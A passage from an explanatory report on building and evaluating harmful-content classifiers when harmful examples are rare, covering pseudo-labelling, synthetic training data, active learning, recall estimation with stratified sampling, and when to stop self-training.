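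The gains shrank as the number of synthetic instructions grew from 20,000 to 100,000, perhaps because many of them were similar. The two-billion-parameter generator led to a higher average PR-AUC than any of the five larger ones that Lee and colleagues tried.

The experiment doesn't show how well this works with few labels, because the original training set had about 87,000 labelled items and Llama Guard 3 had learned from labelled data of its own. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare their method with SMOTE or any other form of interpolation.

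### Training data from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) depend much less on labelled examples. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that describe forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They then translate and paraphrase these texts and disguise some with known jailbreak techniques. To reduce false alarms, they also add harmless texts collected from contractors.

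In automated tests on chemical weapons, a model guarded by these classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in the training data, compared with 14% without the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used synthetic data made in the same way, and its final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version. The new system also had a different design, which reads each answer together with the request and uses the guarded model's internal activations, so the lower rate is weak evidence about the training data.

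Both systems were built for a narrow subject. Covering everything from threats to malware would take a much longer constitution, and any kind of harm that nobody thought to include would be missing from the training data. A random sample of ten harmful requests can also miss a kind of harm, but a team can fix the gap in a constitution by adding a rule, whereas it has no control over what a random sample contains.

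*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a more recent classifier built from a constitution, puts more emphasis on harmless requests. Its constitution lists legitimate contexts for each subject, such as journalism, victim support and defensive security work. Its developers use these contexts to generate harmless requests that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent.

Unlike SMOTE, a language model can generate both examples of new kinds of harm and harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. People can also read the results and reject bad ones.

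Synthetic text may not sound like real users, a weakness that interpolated embeddings don't share. If most of a team's harmful examples come from a language model and most of its harmless ones from live traffic, a classifier could learn to detect the language model's style instead of harm. Generating both classes in the same way reduces this risk. The team still needs real traffic to set the decision threshold, because synthetic examples don't show how often real harmless requests will score highly.

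### Choosing what people label

In active learning, people label the items expected to improve the classifier most. A common rule is to pick the items whose scores are closest to the decision boundary. People label a batch, the classifier is retrained, and the process repeats.

Active learning asks people to label the items that the model can't predict confidently. Self-training leaves these items out because their scores fall below the acceptance threshold. It adds only labels that the model can already predict, and some of those are wrong. In active learning, a wrong guess by the model about an uncertain item doesn't become a training label, because a person supplies the label.

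Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, tested active learning for detecting abuse in Wikipedia comments and tweets. They built pools of 20,000 items in which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive, and revealed each item's existing label only when the algorithm selected it. Each run started with 20 items chosen using keywords, then added batches of 50 until it reached 2,000. The table shows macro F1 for a small pretrained language model.

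| Pool | Abusive share | All 20,000 labels | Best score with up to 2,000 chosen labels | Labels needed for 90% of the full-data score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 50% | 0.920 | 0.920 | 170 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 0.859 | 0.866 | 170 |
| Wikipedia | 5% | 0.807 | 0.855 | 220 |
| Tweets | 50% | 0.939 | 0.938 | 170 |
| Tweets | 10% | 0.904 | 0.902 | 220 |
| Tweets | 5% | 0.844 | 0.856 | 300 |

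When 5% of the items were abusive, the model did better with at most 2,000 chosen labels than with all 20,000. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to class balance. Uncertain items are much more likely to be abusive than random ones, so the labelled set became more balanced as it grew. The comparison slightly favours active learning because it uses the best test score from any point in the run.

Active learning's advantage over random sampling was smaller than one might infer from these numbers. On the Wikipedia pools with 5% and 10% abuse, it needed 100 to 150 fewer labels to reach the 90% mark and raised F1 by two to four points. Much of the efficiency came from pretraining, which let the model learn quickly even from random examples.

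Active learning's advantage could be larger at a prevalence of 0.5%, where random sampling does badly, but the method would also be harder to start. A classifier that has seen only malware requests may confidently score threats as harmless, and an algorithm that selects uncertain items would then never choose them. Self-training has the same weakness, but it also labels those threats harmless, while active learning only leaves them unlabelled.

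### Google's ad-safety classifiers

In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Google Research (2025) combined active learning with labels from a language model. The blogger joejoe1313 (2025) summarizes the steps. A language model first labels a large pool. A clustering program then finds places where items labelled positive and negative overlap. Experts label only these confusing examples, the model trains on their labels, and the process repeats. The team tracks progress with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

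In tests with two small Gemini models, Google replaced about 100,000 ordinary labels with 250 to 450 expert labels and reported equal or better agreement with experts. This reduced the number of labels by a factor of roughly 220 to 400, which is large but far below the factor of 10,000 in the title.

The chosen examples in this comparison were also labeled more carefully, by experts, so some of the gain may come from the better labels and not from the choice of examples. That would still be useful to know, because it would mean a few hundred accurate labels can help more than many thousands of noisy ones. The method looks for places where the language model's labels conflict, so it may miss a group of harmful items that the model consistently labels harmless.

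### Searching for likely positives

The company has only ten harmful examples, so it most urgently needs more. The simplest way to find them is to have people check the requests that a model already flags as harmful.

In the example of the two impure pools, the language model flags 1,445 requests, which the company can check within its budget of 2,000 labels. People would confirm that 450 of them are harmful, whereas checking 1,445 requests chosen at random would find about seven. A much weaker model, with 70% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, would still help. It would flag 5,325 requests, and checking a random 1,445 of those would find about 95 harmful ones.

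Self-training would use the same flags as training labels without checking them, and 995 of the good model's 1,445 flags are wrong. When positives are this rare, the flagged group is small enough for people to check, so there is much less reason to rely on a model's unchecked "harmful" labels.

The resulting sample is biased in several ways:

- 31% of the checked requests are harmful, compared with 0.5% of the pool. A classifier trained on them alone would greatly overestimate the probability of harm on live traffic.
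- Every harmful request in the sample is one that the model flagged. Measured on this sample, the model's recall would be 100%, although it really misses one harmful request in ten.
- The harmless requests in the sample are all lookalikes. They are useful for training, but they don't represent ordinary traffic.

The company could spend its other 555 labels on a random sample of the unflagged requests. The sample would add some of the missing ordinary traffic, but there is about a 75% chance that it would include none of the 50 harmful requests that the model missed.

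Searching by keyword causes similar problems. Kirk and colleagues warn that the datasets in their experiment, one of which selected tweets by keyword, contain mostly explicit abuse and lack variety. A classifier can look efficient on such data because the abuse is easy to recognize. A team can correct for some of this bias if it records how likely each item was to be chosen, as the next section explains.

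### Comparisons that nobody has made

The hate-speech experiment by Shubeli and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. With the same human labels, ordinary self-training made the classifier worse, while filtering the pseudo-labels with Llama 3 made it much better. This is good evidence that a language model can supply information that self-training lacks, but about half the posts in the test sets were hateful.

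The other methods can only be compared by their gains in different experiments. Self-training usually raised F1 by one to five points on WildGuardMix and hate speech, and active learning beat random sampling by about as much. But the datasets, models and versions of F1 differ too much to show which method is best.

No published study appears to compare self-training, language-model labels, synthetic examples and active learning using the same human labels at a prevalence below 1%. None seems to compare SMOTE on embeddings with harmful examples written by a language model either, although both are meant to solve the same problem. Dinută and colleagues used language models to rewrite requests, but the rewrites served as altered copies for FixMatch and its successors, not as examples of new kinds of harm.

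A fair test would have to count every human label, including those used to write prompts, choose thresholds and validate the models, which far outnumbered the training labels in Dinută and colleagues' experiment. It would also have to account for some labels placing a greater burden on annotators than others. Kirk and colleagues point out that items a model classifies with low confidence may take people longer to judge and be more distressing to read, so 2,000 labels chosen by active learning could be considerably more burdensome than 2,000 random ones.

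## How can a team tell whether errors are being amplified?

Whichever method a team uses, it needs human labels that the classifier has never trained on, because a classifier that reinforces its own mistakes can appear to improve on every measure that doesn't rely on human judgment.

### Measures that miss the problem

A classifier can have high accuracy and still miss much of the harmful content. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* gives the example of a keyword filter applied to 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

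Agreement with the pseudo-labels only shows how well the student has copied the teacher. In the simple model from the pseudo-labelling section, when the teacher's mistakes were concentrated, a third-round student could match all the second student's labels with complete confidence and still miss 300 of the 500 harmful requests.

Asking the same model many times doesn't help either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that train on their own most common answer, as in the method described earlier. The majority can be wrong by chance, which happens less often as the number of answers grows. It can also be wrong because the model usually gives the wrong answer, and then collecting more answers makes a wrong majority more likely. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of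 the time, the majority of 101 answers will be right only about 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that this second kind of error generally can't be identified without outside supervision, because a wrong majority can be just as large as a right one.

### How many harmful requests did the classifier miss?

Suppose the company's classifier flags 698 of 100,000 requests, and people check all 698 and find that 200 are harmful. The classifier's recall depends on how many of the other 99,302 requests are harmful. The company draws 1,000 of those at random, and people find none that are harmful.

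The obvious estimate is that the classifier missed nothing and has a recall of 100%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) gives an example in which estimating recall this way produces figures that are much too high on average. A safer calculation uses the rule of three. If people find no harmful items in a random sample of n, the harmful share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here, that gives:

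missed requests ≤ 99,302 × 3 / 1,000 ≈ 298

recall ≥ 200 / (200 + 298) = 40%

This is close to the truth in the running example, where the classifier has missed 300 harmful requests. About one sample in twenty would contain none of them. A typical sample would contain three, but the classifier could then plausibly have missed anywhere from about 60 to 870 requests, and its recall could be anywhere from 19% to 77%.

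Guaranteeing a higher recall takes many more labels, even if people never find a harmful request among them:

| Recall to guarantee | Most requests that can be missed | Random unflagged requests to label |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 133 | 2,200 |
| 80% | 50 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 22 | 13,400 |

Estimating the number of missed requests to within 20% would take about 31,700 random labels. Even the 40% guarantee requires 1,698 labels, including those for the 698 flagged requests, which leaves only 302 of the company's 2,000 labels for training.

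### Using score bands to save labels

A team can reduce the cost by sampling more heavily where missed harm is likely. It divides the unflagged requests into bands by score and labels a random sample from each. If band h contains N_h requests, and people label n_h of them and find k_h harmful, the estimate is:

missed requests = Σ N_h × (k_h / n_h)

Equivalently, each harmful request found counts as 1 divided by its probability of selection. This inverse-probability weighting corrects for the uneven sampling.

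| Score band | Unflagged requests | Labelled | Weight of each label | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 300 | 33 | 2 | 67 |
| Lowest | 87,302 | 500 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 99,302 | 1,000 | | 22 | 267 |

The estimated recall is 200 / 467, or 43%. If the three bands really contain 200, 80 and 20 harmful requests, the estimate of the number missed has a standard error of about 89, compared with 172 for a simple random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 3,700 labels to be as precise.

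The best way to divide the labels is in proportion to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where N_h is the number of comments in the band and p_h is the share of them that are harmful. Nobody knows that share in advance, so *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* recommends first labelling a small pilot sample from each band. On the news comments, the best version of this method saved up to half the labels. On six Reddit forums, where 1.5–7% of visible comments were personal attacks, it saved 15–42%, even though the classifier that sorted the comments had been trained on a different forum.

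Label savings can be larger when errors are rarer. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also use the score to set each item's chance of selection within its band. On a proprietary dataset where the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, 500 labels chosen this way estimated the error rate about as accurately as 3,200 random ones. But on a breast-cancer dataset, sampling by score without bands did slightly worse than random sampling.

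Pinterest samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by their risk score. Dobi and colleagues report that this finds 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 0.5% violations, it made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample much more on high-risk items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights. Making the risk scores less accurate left the estimates almost unbiased but less precise.

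A self-trained classifier can cause this loss of precision when its errors are being amplified, because amplification gives missed harmful requests lower scores and moves them into the lowest band. If all 300 in the example were there, the standard error would rise from 89 to about 228, which is worse than with random sampling. Even if none of the 500 requests labeled in that band were harmful, the band could still contain up to about 520 harmful requests. A team can reduce this risk by using a different model to sort requests into bands, such as one trained only on human labels.

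Mistakes in the audit labels can also distort the recall estimate. One harmless request wrongly labelled harmful in the lowest band would add 175 to the estimated number of harmful requests and lower estimated recall from 43% to 31%. When its measured prevalence jumps, Pinterest relabels the same items and has experts check the violations that most influence the result before accepting the change.

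*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used weighted sampling to check a model that searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women and fetuses. People reviewed a disproportionate number of reports with uncertain scores, and the researchers weighted the results to compensate. They also corrected for the classifier's error rates, but only among reports selected by an initial search, 78% of which were positive. This kind of correction is unstable when positives are rare, as the DARP example showed.

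### What to check in each round

A team should check a sample of the requests that the latest model has labelled harmful for the first time. In the simple model with concentrated mistakes, all 302 new harmful labels in the second round were wrong, although the precision of all harmful labels together was still 20%. If people checked 30 of the new labels and found none correct, the team would know with 95% confidence that less than about 10% of the new labels were correct.

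**New harmless labels.** In the same example, the harmful share of the harmless pseudo-labels doubled from 0.15% to 0.30%. Reliably detecting that increase with random samples would take about 15,700 labels in each round. Checking only the requests that have just received a harmless label for the first time is much easier. At most 1,152 requests were in this group and 150 of them were harmful, so a sample of 50 would contain at least six or seven harmful requests on average. This check can't find old mistakes, such as the 150 threats that the first teacher had already labelled harmless, so the team still has to sample from all unflagged requests occasionally.

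Measuring recall separately for each kind of harm can reveal errors that overall recall hides. The student's overall recall was 40%, but it caught all of the malware and none of the threats or toxins. To see such differences, a team needs a fixed test set with examples of every kind of harm. The examples can come from user reports or targeted searches, because the team uses them to compare models, not to estimate recall on live traffic. Small sets reveal only large changes. If a model catches eight of ten threats, its true recall for threats could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

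A team can check calibration by comparing the average score in each score band with the weighted share of requests that are harmful. The two should be close. If only 29% of the harmful labels accepted above a score of 0.95 are correct, the classifier is far too confident. A gap that widens from round to round is a sign of confirmation bias.

### Compare it with a well-tuned baseline

A self-trained model can pass all these checks and still be no better than a model trained on human labels alone. The team should tune that baseline as carefully as the self-trained model, including its decision threshold, and compare the two when they flag the same number of requests. The total number of harmful requests is the same for both models, so the team can compare their recall without knowing that total. If one model correctly flags 240 harmful requests and the other 200, the first model's recall is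 20% higher.

Oliver, Odena and colleagues showed in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) how much a weak baseline can exaggerate the gains from unlabelled data. They tuned a supervised model and several methods that use unlabelled images, with 1,000 trials for each. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, an earlier paper had reported that one of these methods cut the error rate from 34.9% to 12.4%. In the new comparison, the same method cut it from 20.3% to 16.4%, and pseudo-labelling cut it only to 17.8%. A model pretrained on another labelled image collection and then trained on the 4,000 labels reached 12.1%, better than any method that used unlabelled images. Pretraining did not give convincing results on house-number digits, which were less like the images in that collection.

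Oliver and colleagues also criticized the size of validation sets. Papers that trained on 1,000 labelled digits often used about 7,000 more for validation, but in practice a team with 8,000 labels would train on most of them. A standard bound suggests that measuring a model's error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 validation labels, and the methods often differed by about one point or less. With validation sets a tenth the size of the training set, the researchers could not reliably tell which method was best.

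Later work has found similar problems. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) examined text classifiers trained on labels from rules and other cheap sources. Training on the human-labelled validation data alone beat methods designed for cheap labels in almost all cases. Even when those methods also used the human labels, they barely beat a baseline that trains on the cheap labels first and then on the human ones. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), a benchmark of more realistic tasks, also compares such methods with a model trained only on the validation labels.

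Pretrained models make the baseline of training on the labelled data alone harder to beat. In one set of 12 image-classification results in *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025), FixMatch did better than this baseline in six cases and worse in the other six. Its largest gain was about 7 percentage points, and its largest loss was 33.

### When to stop

More rounds can help at first and then do harm. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, prove this for linear regression, where each new model learns from the previous model's predictions on fresh data. Each round removes some of the noise from the original labels, but also some of the real signal. In their simplest case, the signal lies in one direction, along which the data vary s times as much as in any other. If there are 1 + τ variables for every training item, the share of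 the signal that remains after t rounds is:

(s / (s + τ))^(t + 1)

Each round divides the error from the original noise by 1 + τ. With s = 25 and τ = 1, that error halves every round, while 79% of the signal remains after five rounds and 44% after twenty. The total error can therefore fall at first and then rise. Weak signals disappear faster, so the signal for a rare kind of harm might be lost while the average error is still falling.

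Wu and colleagues also derive a way to choose the best stopping point from the training data. Their proof assumes linear regression with bell-curve inputs and independent data in every round, so it doesn't cover harmful-content classifiers. A team training one of those has to rely on human labels instead. It could set its standards in advance and keep a new model only if:

- people confirm a minimum share of its new harmful labels, such as 80%;
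- the weighted estimate of missed harmful requests has not risen;
- recall has not clearly fallen for any kind of harm; and
- it finds more harmful requests than the baseline when both flag the same number.

If the model fails any of these tests, the team should return to the previous model and stop.

With few positives, this rule can rarely confirm an improvement. If the held-out set contains ten harmful requests, the new model would have to catch at least six that the old model missed, while still catching every one the old model caught, for the difference in recall to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Repeated testing also makes a false pass more likely. If each round has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five rounds will. The team should therefore keep a final random sample that it never uses to choose between models. Even that sample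 can't reveal a kind of harm that it doesn't contain, or one that the human labellers consistently misjudge.

Because small declines are hard to detect, it makes sense to stop after one round unless there is clear evidence that another would help. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) offers some support for this. On mathematics problems, training on answers from a fixed earlier model was much more stable than updating the answers during training, and it performed about as well.

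### When people can review only a fixed number of requests

Many teams have a fixed number of reviewers, so flagging more requests doesn't mean that people will check more of them. Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, propose a measure that takes this limit into account:

M = recall × min(1, review capacity / number flagged)

M is the share of harmful items that reviewers would find if they chose flagged items at random whenever there were too many to check. The good teacher from the earlier sections, with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, catches 75% of the harmful requests and flags 1,370 requests in total. If reviewers can check 500 of these and choose them at random, they will find about 137 harmful ones, so M is 0.27. They will find about 280 if they check the 500 with the highest scores instead.

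Fraiman and Fraiman tested this approach on credit-card records, resampled so that 0.5% to 5% of clients defaulted. With 10,000 clients, 200 future defaulters and 600 reviews, a random forest with an adjusted threshold found about 60 defaulters. With the default threshold, it found fewer than one because it flagged hardly anyone. Reviewing 600 clients at random, which is a fairer comparison, would find 12. SMOTE helped the random forest less than adjusting the threshold did, and it barely helped a support vector machine.

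When the scores are fixed, the best a team can do is review the highest-scoring items. Accounting for the review limit during training can improve the ranking. Fraiman and Fraiman did this with a support vector machine by keeping only the training examples that helped it find the most defaulters within the limit. In most settings, it found more defaulters than the version with only an adjusted threshold.

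A review limit also makes one kind of amplification easier to see. In the simple model, recall stayed at 40% in the second round, but the number of flagged requests rose from 698 to 1,000. If people reviewed 500 randomly chosen flagged requests in each round, they would find about 143 harmful ones in the first and 100 in the second. The company would notice this decline without paying for extra labels. But because reviewers check only flagged requests, they would never see the threats and toxin requests that the classifier labels harmless.
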